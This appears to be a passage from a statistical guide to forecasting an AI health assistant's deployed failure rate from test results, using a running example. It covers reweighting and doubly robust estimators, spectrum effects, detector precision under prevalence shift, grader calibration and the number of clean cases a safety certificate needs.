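Third, the grader must have the same error rates in both settings. Suppose 12% of replies to difficult conversations are unsafe, and no grader marks a safe reply as unsafe. Clinicians who catch nine in ten unsafe replies will record a failure rate of 10.8%, and an automated grader that catches six in ten will record 7.2%. If the company used clinicians for its test and the automated grader after release, the assistant would seem to have improved. The company can detect this by having both graders mark the same mix of test and live conversations, with the source of each conversation hidden.

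A related problem arises when the company grades only some live conversations, such as those that users complained about. These probably contain more failures than other conversations of the same type, so their failure rate is probably too high to represent the type as a whole. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with settings like this, where outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision selected.

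Even a consistent grader can measure the wrong thing. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers preferred notes written with the help of a language model, but the model did not help them test the patients who needed testing.

### The spectrum effect

Diagnostic tests in medicine show one way invariance can fail within a type. A test can look accurate in a study of clearly ill and clearly healthy people, then perform worse on patients whose disease is early or mild. Ransohoff and Feinstein first described this variation between groups of patients in 1978, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) call it the spectrum effect in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*.

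Many diseases are a matter of degree, so a test's measured accuracy depends on which people a study includes. In an example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A slightly inaccurate measurement will rarely misclassify someone whose true value is 12, but it will often misclassify someone at 7.1. A study that compares people at 12 with people at 5 will therefore report higher accuracy than a study of the general population, even if both use the same device.

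Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A study in the general population finds 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the first study's figures, but 50% according to the second's. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a significant association between how common a disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity.

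Emergencies vary in the same way. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than an emergency required:

| Emergency | Replies | Care not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or aortic dissection | 128 | 0 (0%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Severe asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |

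All of these would be high-risk conversations in the running example. A company that tested only the four textbook emergencies would see no failures in 128 replies, and its forecast for asthma attacks would be badly wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool recognizes classic presentations but fails when the danger depends on how a condition is developing. In some replies about asthma, it mentioned a warning sign of respiratory failure and then dismissed it.

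The combined failure rate in the last two rows is 52%, but those rows cover only two medical situations, so this is not an estimate for emergencies in general. The cases were also written descriptions, and the tool had to choose one of four urgency levels. In a normal conversation, it might have given more qualified advice.

Reweighting by case type cannot correct for a spectrum effect within a type. The company could divide high-risk conversations into classic and less obvious emergencies, if it can distinguish them by the opening message, but each group would then need enough tested cases. It could also draw its high-risk test conversations at random from a pilot, so that both kinds appear in their natural proportions. Usher-Smith and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating diagnostic tests in the population where doctors will use them and reporting how severe the disease was among the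 participants.

### Detectors and the reverse assumption

Outcome invariance means that the chance of failure, given a case's features, is the same in deployment as in the test. People who evaluate detectors, which flag cases of a certain class such as emergencies or attacks, often assume instead that the detector's scores within each true class have the same distribution in deployment as in the test, while the prevalence of the class changes. This is called prevalence shift.

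A detector's precision is the share of flagged cases that truly belong to the class. It depends on the prevalence π, the true-positive rate TPR (another name for sensitivity) and the false-positive rate FPR (one minus the specificity):

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose the health company buys a detector that flags 90% of emergencies and 1% of other conversations. If half the conversations in a test are emergencies, the detector's precision is 98.9%. In deployment, where emergencies make up 0.5% of conversations, its precision is 31%.

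Published tests of detectors often have a far higher share of positive cases than real use would. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors for AI agents hijacked by instructions planted in the material they read. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained gave a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. At its alert threshold, it flagged 77% of attacked sessions and 19% of the others. In their test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, about 80% of its alerts would be correct. At an assumed attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. The 88% figure is the same at every attack rate, so it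 does not reflect this drop in the share of correct alerts.

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, compare the two assumptions for medical markers, such as a gene variant that raises the risk of cancer. In their example, the chance of disease after a positive result is 75% in one population and 80% in a second, where the disease is more common. Assuming that this chance stays fixed gives an estimate of 75% for the second population, while assuming fixed sensitivity and specificity gives 85%. Both estimates are wrong because the marker and the other causes of the disease are all more common in the second population. Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that none of these measures is an intrinsic property of a marker, and that the right assumption depends on why the populations differ.

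How the evaluator chose the test cases often determines whether an AI detector's true-positive and false-positive rates carry over to deployment. If the evaluator picked 500 emergencies and 500 other conversations, each at random from its class in deployment, the prevalence is artificial but the conversations within each class are representative. Both rates then carry over, but the evaluator has to recalculate the precision using the deployed prevalence. The rates do not carry over if the evaluator picked textbook emergencies, because the spectrum effect applies to detectors too.

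### Changes in users and changes in their data

A fault in the software that records features can look like a change in the users. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening falls when people listen less, and more of them then cancel. It also falls when the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, but those users are no more likely to cancel than before.

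Weighting can reproduce a change in who the users are by counting similar cases in older, labelled data more heavily. It cannot reproduce a change in how software produces the features. Leest and colleagues simulated both and measured the average error in estimates of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of true cases found:

| Change | Error if one assumes no change | Error after weighting |
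|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Listening data lost for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

When the software lost data, weighting gave worse results than not weighting. It gave extra weight to past users with zero recorded activity, most of whom had stopped listening, but many of the users newly recorded with zero activity were still listening. Outcome invariance had failed for the recorded features, even though the users' behaviour had not changed.

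Leest and colleagues reproduce such a fault in the older data, run the model on the damaged data and compare the predictions with the known outcomes. They then use weights to account for any change in the population, based only on features that the fault did not affect. The weights still require coverage and a stable relation between those features and everything else. In their main experiments, they also assumed that engineers had already identified each fault, and identifying it may be the hardest part in practice.

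The health company could face the same problem. Suppose its app attaches a list of the user's medicines to the opening message, and the company uses the list to recognize difficult conversations. If a fault removes the list from half of the difficult conversations and the company counts those as routine, the recorded share of difficult conversations falls from 9.5% to 4.75%. The failure rate forecast with the mixture identity falls from 2.1% to 1.5%. But the users are as ill as before, and the assistant is advising many of them without knowing which medicines they take. To estimate the real effect, the company would have to delete the lists from half of its difficult test conversations, run the assistant again and ask clinicians to grade the new replies.

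## Reweighting results to the deployment mix

If outcome invariance and coverage hold, the health company can choose among several estimators of its deployed failure rate. The right one depends on how much detail it has about users' conversations and how many features it wants to adjust for.

### Weighting by case type

The simplest estimator gives every tested conversation the weight of its type:

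weight = share of the type in deployment / share of the type in the test

weighted failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed conversations / number of conversations tested

| Case type | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947 | 19 | 18 |
| Difficult | 0.095 / 0.048 = 1.979 | 12 | 23.75 |
| High-risk | 0.005 / 0.002 = 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 31 | 41.75 |

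Dividing 41.75 by 2,000 gives 2.09%, compared with the raw 1.55%. This matches the earlier answer because weighting is another form of the mixture identity. With weights, the company can also attach them to individual conversations, use them for other statistics such as average severity, and extend them to more features.

Weighting can also change which version of a system looks better. Suppose a second version of the assistant failed in 10 of the 1,900 routine conversations and 18 of the 96 difficult ones. Its raw failure rate would be 1.40%, better than the first version's 1.55%, but its weighted rate would be 2.25%, worse than the first version's 2.09%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the reversal would remain in a much larger test with the same rates. Steingrimsson and colleagues make the general point that when measured error is biased for the target population, using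 it to select a model may lead to a poor choice.

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights reduce precision because the result depends more on some conversations than on others. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the company, this is 2,000² / 2,106, or about 1,899. Reweighting seems to have cost it only 5% of its test.

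That is too optimistic even for the overall average, because the formula uses only the weights, and the difficult conversations have both larger weights and more variable outcomes than the routine ones. The standard error of the weighted failure rate is about 0.38 percentage points, about the same as a random sample of 1,400 deployed conversations would give.

The effective sample size of 1,899 does not show how well the test covers high-risk conversations. Their weight of 2.5 makes four conversations count as ten in the average, but the company has still seen only four replies to emergencies. If one of the four had been a failure, the overall estimate would have risen from 2.09% to 2.21%, while the estimate for emergencies would have risen from 0% to 25%. If the test had contained no emergencies, the effective sample size would have been about 1,903, slightly higher than with them. The overall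 effective sample size can therefore be high even when one type of case is missing from the test. The company should report the number of tested conversations of each type (1,900, 96 and 4) beside the overall figure.

### Weights from a classifier

Weighting by type works well with three types. If the company wanted to adjust for ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is over 65 or writes in a second language, it would have 1,024 types, and most would contain few tested conversations or none. Steingrimsson and colleagues instead obtain weights from a classifier that separates test cases from deployment cases:

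1. Pool the tested conversations with a random sample of deployed ones, which do not need grades.
2. Train a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to estimate *p*(*x*), the probability that a conversation with features *x* came from the test.
3. Give each tested conversation the weight (1 − *p*(*x*)) / *p*(*x*). This is the inverse of the odds that it came from the test, so statisticians call it an inverse-odds weight.
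4. Add up the weights of the failed conversations and divide by *n*₀, the number of deployed conversations in the pool.

With *L* again for the loss (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the estimator is

estimate = (1/*n*₀) × sum over tested cases of [(1 − *p*(*x*)) / *p*(*x*)] × *L*

Suppose the company pools its 2,000 tested conversations with 10,000 from its pilot, of which 9,000 are routine, 950 difficult and 50 high-risk. The inverse odds are 9,000 / 1,900 = 4.74 for a routine conversation, 9.90 for a difficult one and 12.5 for a high-risk one. These are the earlier weights multiplied by five, because the pilot sample is five times as large as the test. Dividing by 10,000 instead of 2,000 removes this factor of five, and the estimate is again 2.09%.

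Analysts prefer this route to dividing one estimated density by another because good methods exist for estimating a probability from many features, while estimating a density becomes difficult with even a moderate number (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*).

The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate as well as correctly ordered. A tested conversation with *p* = 0.02 has a weight of 49, and one with *p* = 0.01 has a weight of 99, so a small error in a low probability can double a conversation's influence.

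The company also has to choose the features carefully, because a classifier will use any difference between the two sets, including differences in punctuation that have nothing to do with failure. Weighting on these irrelevant differences makes the weights less even without removing any bias. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2022), which covers methods for clinical trials, recommends including as many features as possible that might change a treatment's effect. It also cites recent work that gives priority to features related to the outcome. In practice, the choice often depends on which data are available. One project described in the review carried the results of ten trials of treatments for drug and alcohol problems over to patients in a national database, adjusting for nine features chosen partly because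 both sources had recorded them.

Steingrimsson and colleagues plot an example of a useful feature in artificial data. Both the inverse-odds weight and the squared error increase with this feature, so the mean squared error is higher in the target population (0.74) than in the source population (0.47). If the error had decreased as the weight increased, the source figure would have overstated the target error.

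### Predicting failures in deployment

The company can also start from the deployed conversations. It uses its graded test to fit an outcome model *h*(*x*), which predicts the probability of failure from a conversation's features. It then applies the model to each conversation in the pilot sample and averages the predictions:

estimate = (1/*n*₀) × sum over deployed cases of *h*(*x*)

This method requires the same data as inverse-odds weighting. If case type is the only feature, *h* is 1%, 12.5% or 0%, and the estimate is again 2.09%. The two methods give different answers when the company adds features and has to simplify, for instance by assuming that age and the number of medicines affect failure independently.

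An outcome model usually gives a more precise estimate because no single conversation has a very large weight. Its weakness is that it makes a prediction for any input. If no tested conversation involved a child who had taken an overdose, a regression will still give a failure probability for such a conversation by extending patterns it found among adults. The company's test also has only 31 failures, too few to fit a model with many features.

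### Combining the two models

The doubly robust estimator uses both models. It starts with the average prediction for the deployed cases and adds a correction based on the outcome model's errors in the test. With *w*(*x*) for the inverse-odds weight,

estimate = (1/*n*₀) × [sum over deployed cases of *h*(*x*) + sum over tested cases of *w*(*x*) × (*L* − *h*(*x*))]

Morrison and colleagues proved that, in large samples, this gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. The company's numbers show why:

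- **The outcome model is wrong.** Suppose it predicts 1.55% for every conversation. The first term is then 1.55%. With correct weights, the weighted average of the actual failures is 2.09%, so the correction is 2.09% − 1.55% = 0.54%, and the total is 2.09%.
- **The weights are wrong.** Suppose every tested conversation counts equally, but the outcome model has the right rate for each type. The first term is 2.09%. The model's errors average zero within each type, so they add up to zero whatever the weights are, and the total is again 2.09%.
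- **Both are wrong.** With a prediction of 1.55% for every conversation and equal weights, the first term is 1.55% and the correction is zero. The estimate is no better than the raw score.

Real models are usually only somewhat wrong. Suppose the outcome model predicts a 10% failure rate for difficult conversations instead of 12.5%, and the weighting model gives them a weight of 1.5 instead of 1.979. The outcome model alone would underestimate the deployed failure rate by 0.24 percentage points, weighting alone by 0.29 points, and the combination by only 0.06 points. The combination's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is small when both models are fairly good. For the same reason, analysts can use flexible machine-learning methods for both models and still get valid confidence intervals, provided they fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another.

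None of this relaxes outcome invariance or coverage. If either fails, a doubly robust estimate can still be wrong.

### A simulation and a lung-screening study

Morrison and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data with ten correlated features. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 1,000 observations, fitted a prediction model on part of the source data and estimated the model's Brier score in the target population. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the yes-or-no outcome. They created a wrong model by leaving out squared terms.

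| Estimator | Average error relative to the true score |
|---|---|
| Source data without adjustment | −12% |
| Weighting, correct weights | 0.1% |
| Weighting, wrong weights | −2.9% |
| Outcome model, correct | 0.1% |
| Outcome model, wrong | −9.4% |
| Doubly robust, only the weights wrong | 0.1% |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model wrong | −0.2% |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | −6.4% |

In the last row, where both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was further from the truth than the estimate from the same wrong weights alone. Adding a second model can therefore make the estimate worse, and an analyst usually can't tell from the data which row applies. A more flexible doubly robust version, which let each feature have a curved effect, was off by 1.1%.

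They also applied the methods to a model that predicts whether a current or former smoker will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The source data came from 25,825 participants in the CT-scan arm of a large American screening trial. The target population was everyone in the United States who met the trial's entry criteria, represented by 189 people from a national health survey. The two groups differed a good deal. Among trial participants, 6% had not finished high school, compared with 36% in the survey, and 4% had previously had cancer, compared with 22%.

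The three adjusted Brier scores were similar, at 0.052 for weighting and 0.049 for both the outcome model and the doubly robust estimator, and all were substantially higher than the unadjusted score. The standard error from weighting was 53% larger than from the outcome model and 12% larger than from the doubly robust estimator. Nobody can check these estimates because the survey did not follow people to see who developed cancer. Agreement among the methods offers limited reassurance, since all three use the same features and assume outcome invariance.

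To check the adjustments against known outcomes, Morrison and colleagues split the trial's participants into an artificial source and target and predicted who would have a positive first scan. The unadjusted score differed from the score computed from the target's real outcomes by about 11%, while all three adjusted scores were within 1% of it. The assumptions held by design because the split depended on recorded features.

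### Extreme weights and truncation

A weight becomes extreme when a kind of case is fairly common in deployment but almost absent from the test. Suppose 2% of deployed conversations were about infants, but only one of the 2,000 tested conversations was. That conversation would have a weight of 40, and if the assistant failed in it, that single failure would add two percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The effective sample size would be about 1,140, even if all the other weights were equal.

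Analysts often respond by truncating the weights, replacing every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it. If the company capped its weights at 1.5, difficult conversations would count as 7.2% of deployment instead of 9.5%, and the estimated failure rate would fall from 2.09% to 1.80% (or 1.85% if it then rescaled the weights to average one). The effective sample size would rise from 1,899 to about 1,970, but only because the cap undoes part of the correction.

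Without rescaling, the amount lost is

bias = −(sum over capped types of share of the test × (weight − cap) × failure rate)

Developers tend to have too few tests of the cases on which their systems fail most, so the types of case with the largest weights often have the highest failure rates. Capping the weights then makes the system look safer than it is. A cap may still be worthwhile if a single conversation would otherwise dominate the result, but the developer should show the estimate under several caps.

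### When a high effective sample size is misleading

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a more extreme case of a diagnostic that improved without solving the problem. They used one language-model system's logged answers to 4,961 prompts to estimate how well several other systems would answer the same prompts. To correct for the change of system, rather than a change of users, they weighted each logged answer by how many times more likely the new system was to produce it than the old one.

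| New system | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilized weights | Logged answers typical of the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and instructions | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

With raw weights, the 4,961 answers had an effective sample size of only 20 to 35 equally weighted answers for the three systems that really differed. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights so that they varied steadily with a quality score and averaged one. The effective sample size rose above 80% of the actual number of answers, and the typical error of the estimated scores fell by 84%. But the weighted estimates put a pair of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, compared with 38% before smoothing and 50% for guessing.

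One reason, shown in the last column, is that the old system had rarely given the kind of answer the new ones would give, and smoothing the weights can't supply the missing answers. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights are nearly equal, which pulls each estimate towards the old system's average. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. For a system identical to the old one, all the raw weights should have been equal, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but it was only 26%.

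Stabilization did raise the doubly robust estimator's accuracy in ordering pairs, from 78% to 91%. The best method, at 94%, ran each new system on the prompts and scored the fresh answers, without using weights. Whenever the health company updates its assistant, it can likewise run the new version on its test conversations instead of reweighting replies from the old one.

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a limit on precision that applies to case types. Suppose a region contains a share α of the target population and a share β of the source, and outcomes within it have a standard deviation of at least σ. However the analyst smooths the weights, a weighted estimate from *n* cases then has

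standard error ≥ σ × α / √(β*n*)

Another factor, which is always at least one, accounts for differences within the region. For the high-risk conversations, β*n* is four. If the assistant failed in 10% of emergencies, σ would be 0.3. In the average over all conversations, α is 0.005, so these conversations would add a standard error of at least 0.075 percentage points, which is negligible. In a claim about emergencies alone, α is 1 and the standard error is at least 15 points, so four conversations are too few to support the claim.

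### Balancing weights and a narrower target population

Inverse-odds weights rarely make the test match the deployed population exactly, even on the features the classifier used, but balancing weights do so by construction. The analyst lists the features that must match, then finds the most even set of weights that makes their weighted averages in the test equal their averages in the deployed population. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025), in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, note that balancing weights tend to give smaller errors than inverse-probability weights when estimating treatment effects. These weights work if the average outcome is a linear combination of the matched features.

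When coverage fails, there may be no weights that make the test match deployment. If everyone in the test is under 60 and the average age in deployment is 62, no set of non-negative weights can make the average ages equal. Finding no solution is useful because it shows the analyst that coverage has failed, whereas an outcome model would have produced an estimate without any warning. The analyst can settle for an approximate match, but the remaining imbalance may bias the result.

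The alternative is to narrow the target population to cases the test covers. Ling and colleagues give the example of a trial that enrolled only people with a body mass index above 35. Its results can't extend to people at risk of obesity with a lower index, so researchers would have to choose a different target population or run a different trial.

Suppose the health company had tested no high-risk conversations. It could then claim a failure rate of 2.10% for the other 99.5% of conversations. Because this is almost the same number as before, readers could easily miss that the claim no longer covers emergencies. The narrower claim is most useful if the company also narrows the product, for example by sending every conversation with signs of an emergency to a nurse. Otherwise, the claim leaves out conversations that the product still handles.

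Some methods automatically narrow the target population. Trimming drops cases where one group is almost absent, and overlap weights give most influence to cases that could plausibly have come from either group. Barnard and colleagues object that researchers may end up answering a different question from the one they asked. The new population can also be hard to describe, which matters for a public claim because a user can't tell whether "conversations that resemble both our test and our traffic" includes hers.

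Barnard and colleagues propose a compromise for comparing two treatments. Their weights match the two groups to each other on every listed feature, but match them to the target population only on features for which coverage holds. The comparison still applies to the original target if those features include everything that changes the treatment's effect. Otherwise, it applies to a slightly different population. A company could use the same idea to compare two versions of an assistant that it had tested on different conversations, but the method doesn't directly help estimate the failure rate of a single version.

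### When only summary statistics are available

Sometimes the evaluator cannot see individual deployment cases. A hospital that plans to use the assistant might provide the average age of its patients and the percentage with diabetes, but not their records. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) develops two ways to reweight using such figures.

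The simpler one is entropy balancing, a kind of balancing weight. It chooses non-negative weights *p*ᵢ that add up to one and minimize

sum over tested cases of *p*ᵢ × log(*n* × *p*ᵢ)

while making the weighted averages in the test equal the published ones. This sum is zero when all weights are equal and increases as they become less even. The solution always has the form

*p*ᵢ ∝ exp(λ₁ × feature 1 + λ₂ × feature 2 + …)

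where the computer finds the λs that produce the match. If the hospital published only the shares of difficult and high-risk conversations, 9.5% and 0.5%, entropy balancing would give the company weights in the same proportions as 0.947, 1.979 and 2.5.

In large samples, entropy balancing gives the right average if the outcome depends linearly on the matched features or if the true weights have the exponential form above. It can fail when features matter in combination. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients are over 65, 20% take several medicines and 15% are in both groups, but the hospital publishes only the first two figures. If age and medicines are unrelated in the test, entropy balancing will keep them unrelated and give patients in both groups 6% of the total weight. If the AI fails on 20% of those patients and 1% of everyone else, the forecast failure rate would be 2.14%, but the true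 rate would be 3.85%.

The 2026 method separates the formula for the weights from the list of published averages. The analyst chooses a formula, which can include combinations of features, then sets its parameters so that the weighted test matches the averages. The formula can have at most one more parameter than there are averages. If it has fewer, the analyst can use the leftover information to test statistically whether the formula fits. The method also accounts for the limited number of patients behind the hospital's averages.

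The researchers compared the methods in 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting, with 250 to 1,000 source cases. When the true weights had the exponential form, both methods had little bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the weights also depended on a combination of two features, entropy balancing was biased, and a larger sample did not help. The new method remained accurate when the researchers gave it the correct formula, but it was biased with the wrong one. An evaluator in the hospital example would have to know that age and medicines are related, which the published averages don't show.

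Averages are even less informative about rare cases. Two hospitals with the same average patient age can have very different numbers of patients over 90. If an evaluator can ask for only a few figures, the share of each case type is more useful than the mean of any feature.

### Adding a model grader

All these estimators assume that people have graded the test cases. Human grading is expensive, so developers often use a language model as a grader. Its grades are cheap enough to collect for deployed conversations too, so they are a natural addition to an outcome model.

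Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the doubly robust estimator to ratings that depend on who gives them, such as how harmful a reply seems. They ask a language model to rate each reply as a person with a given age, ethnicity or other characteristic would. The outcome model then uses this "persona" rating as an additional feature for predicting the human rating. They also divide each human rating's weight by the probability that a similar rater would finish the task. Without this adjustment, the ratings would under-represent people who tend to give up on disturbing material.

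The persona ratings don't have to be accurate. If they are poor, the outcome model gains little from them, but the weighted human ratings still correct its errors. Guerdan and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which they controlled how much the raters and conversations differed from the target and how many raters dropped out. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating:

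| Method | Fully simulated | Real conversations, ratings by GPT-5 | Real conversations, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the available ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Persona ratings only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned in one step | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The second dataset used GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones. Even where the ratings were human, the researchers simulated the dropout and made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the human ratings. The best method achieved 86% in that column, well below the promised 95%. Weighting alone failed because the weights had to come from numerical summaries of the text as well as raters' characteristics, and they were too inaccurate to use without an outcome model.

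Landesberg and Narayan have a cheap model score every reply and a more expensive grader, GPT-5 in their experiment, score a small sample. They use that sample to learn how to convert the cheap model's scores to the expensive grader's scale, a step called calibration. Intervals based on the cheap model's raw scores never contained the expensive grader's average, while those based on calibrated scores did about 95% of the time. They recommend checking the calibration on 50 to 200 newly graded replies whenever the system or its users change. In their experiment, this check flagged a deliberately unhelpful system that the calibrated scores overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

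Calibration can give biased estimates when the calibration sample and the test have different shares of positive cases, which matters when failures are rare. In a separate experiment on which of two answers people preferred, Landesberg and Narayan compared calibration with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects a count using the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Calibration was much more precise than the formula when both shares were about 51%. When they changed the calibration sample's share to 30% or 70%, the calibrated estimate was off by 14 percentage points in the direction of the change, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate had almost no bias. If the health company calibrated an automated grader on a sample deliberately filled with unsafe replies, it would overestimate its failure rate. It could avoid this by drawing the calibration sample at random within each case type, or by using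 the sample with extra unsafe replies only to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

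## How many hard cases a certificate needs

The company used reweighting to estimate its average failure rate at 2.09%. A certificate needs an upper bound, and the number of cases required depends on whether the certificate covers all conversations or only the high-risk ones.

### A certificate for the average and one for emergencies

Even if the assistant failed in every emergency, its average failure rate would rise by only half a percentage point. The company can therefore bound the average without testing any emergencies, by assuming the assistant fails in all of them.

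The company can't work in the other direction, from the average to emergencies, because the mixture identity implies only that

failure rate on a type ≤ average failure rate / share of the type in deployment

With an average of 3% and a share of 0.5%, the right-hand side is 600%, which sets no limit. The company would have to show that the average is below 0.005% to guarantee from the average alone that fewer than 1% of emergencies go wrong. It can't, because routine conversations contribute about 0.9 percentage points to the average. A certificate for emergencies therefore has to come from tests on emergencies, and the company has run four of those tests.

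### The bound after a clean test

If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If an assistant is tested on four emergencies and fails in none of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in emergencies is 52.7%. An assistant that failed in half of all emergencies would still pass such a test about one time in 16.

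When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). With 300 clean cases, the rule gives 1% and the exact formula gives 0.99%. With four, the rule gives 75%, which is too high, so small samples need the exact formula.

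The table gives the number of clean cases needed for each of several limits and the number of random conversations the company would have to search to find that many emergencies.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean cases needed | Random conversations at a 0.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5,800 |
| 5% | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 6 million |

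The last column gives averages. The company would need about 66,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least 299 emergencies. Its pilot sample of 10,000 conversations contains 50 emergencies. Even if the assistant handled all of them safely, the bound would be 5.8%.

The middle column does not depend on how rare emergencies are. A type that made up half of all conversations would also need 299 clean cases for a 1% limit, but the company could collect them in an afternoon. Finding enough cases of a rare type takes longer, which is why developers often look for hard cases deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up.

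Birbil and Chi (2026) prove in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* that even the best method based on independent random samples needs a number of samples inversely proportional to the failure rate it is meant to detect. Certifying a limit ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many cases.

### When some replies fail

A single failure doesn't make a certificate impossible. Clopper and Pearson published the general bound in 1934. After *k* failures in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%:

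sum over *i* from 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. A computer solves the equation for *p*. When *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the formula for a clean test. For the 12 failures in 96 difficult conversations, the bound is 19.5%, well above the observed 12.5%.

Allowing a few failures is often better, because even a good system can easily fail a test that permits none. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate in emergencies is 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit. The table shows how likely the assistant is to earn the certificate.

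| Failures allowed | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The company has to choose its row before the test. If it planned for 299 cases, saw one failure and then extended the test to 473, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The company would claim 95% confidence when the procedure provides about 92%.

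The number of cases a certificate needs rises steeply as the true error rate gets close to the limit. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Their system's first suggestion was wrong about 19% of the time in the tenth of ultra-rare cases where it was most confident. They calculate that certifying an error rate of at most 20% in that group, with 90% confidence, would take about 2,660 cases from the group, which means collecting records from about 26,600 patients. For a limit of 30%, about 50 cases from the group would be enough.

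### Combining bounds over several types

Suppose the company publishes a separate 95% bound for each of its three case types. Each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides a total permitted error of 5% equally among the three bounds, giving each 1.67%. Each bound then has 98.3% confidence, and all three hold together with at least 95% confidence.

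| Case type | Failures | 95% bound | 98.3% bound | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 19 of 1,900 | 1.46% | 1.61% | 90% |
| Difficult | 12 of 96 | 19.5% | 21.6% | 9.5% |
| High-risk | 0 of 4 | 52.7% | 64.1% | 0.5% |

The correction requires relatively few extra cases when a test is large enough to be useful. For a limit of 1%, it raises the number of clean cases needed from 299 to 408 with three types, and to 528 with ten.

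Weighting the 98.3% bounds by the deployment mix gives a bound on the average:

0.90 × 1.61% + 0.095 × 21.6% + 0.005 × 64.1% ≈ 3.8%

Using the 95% bounds instead would give 3.4%, but would guarantee only 85% confidence. The 3.8% figure is cautious because it assumes all three rates are at their upper limits at once, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

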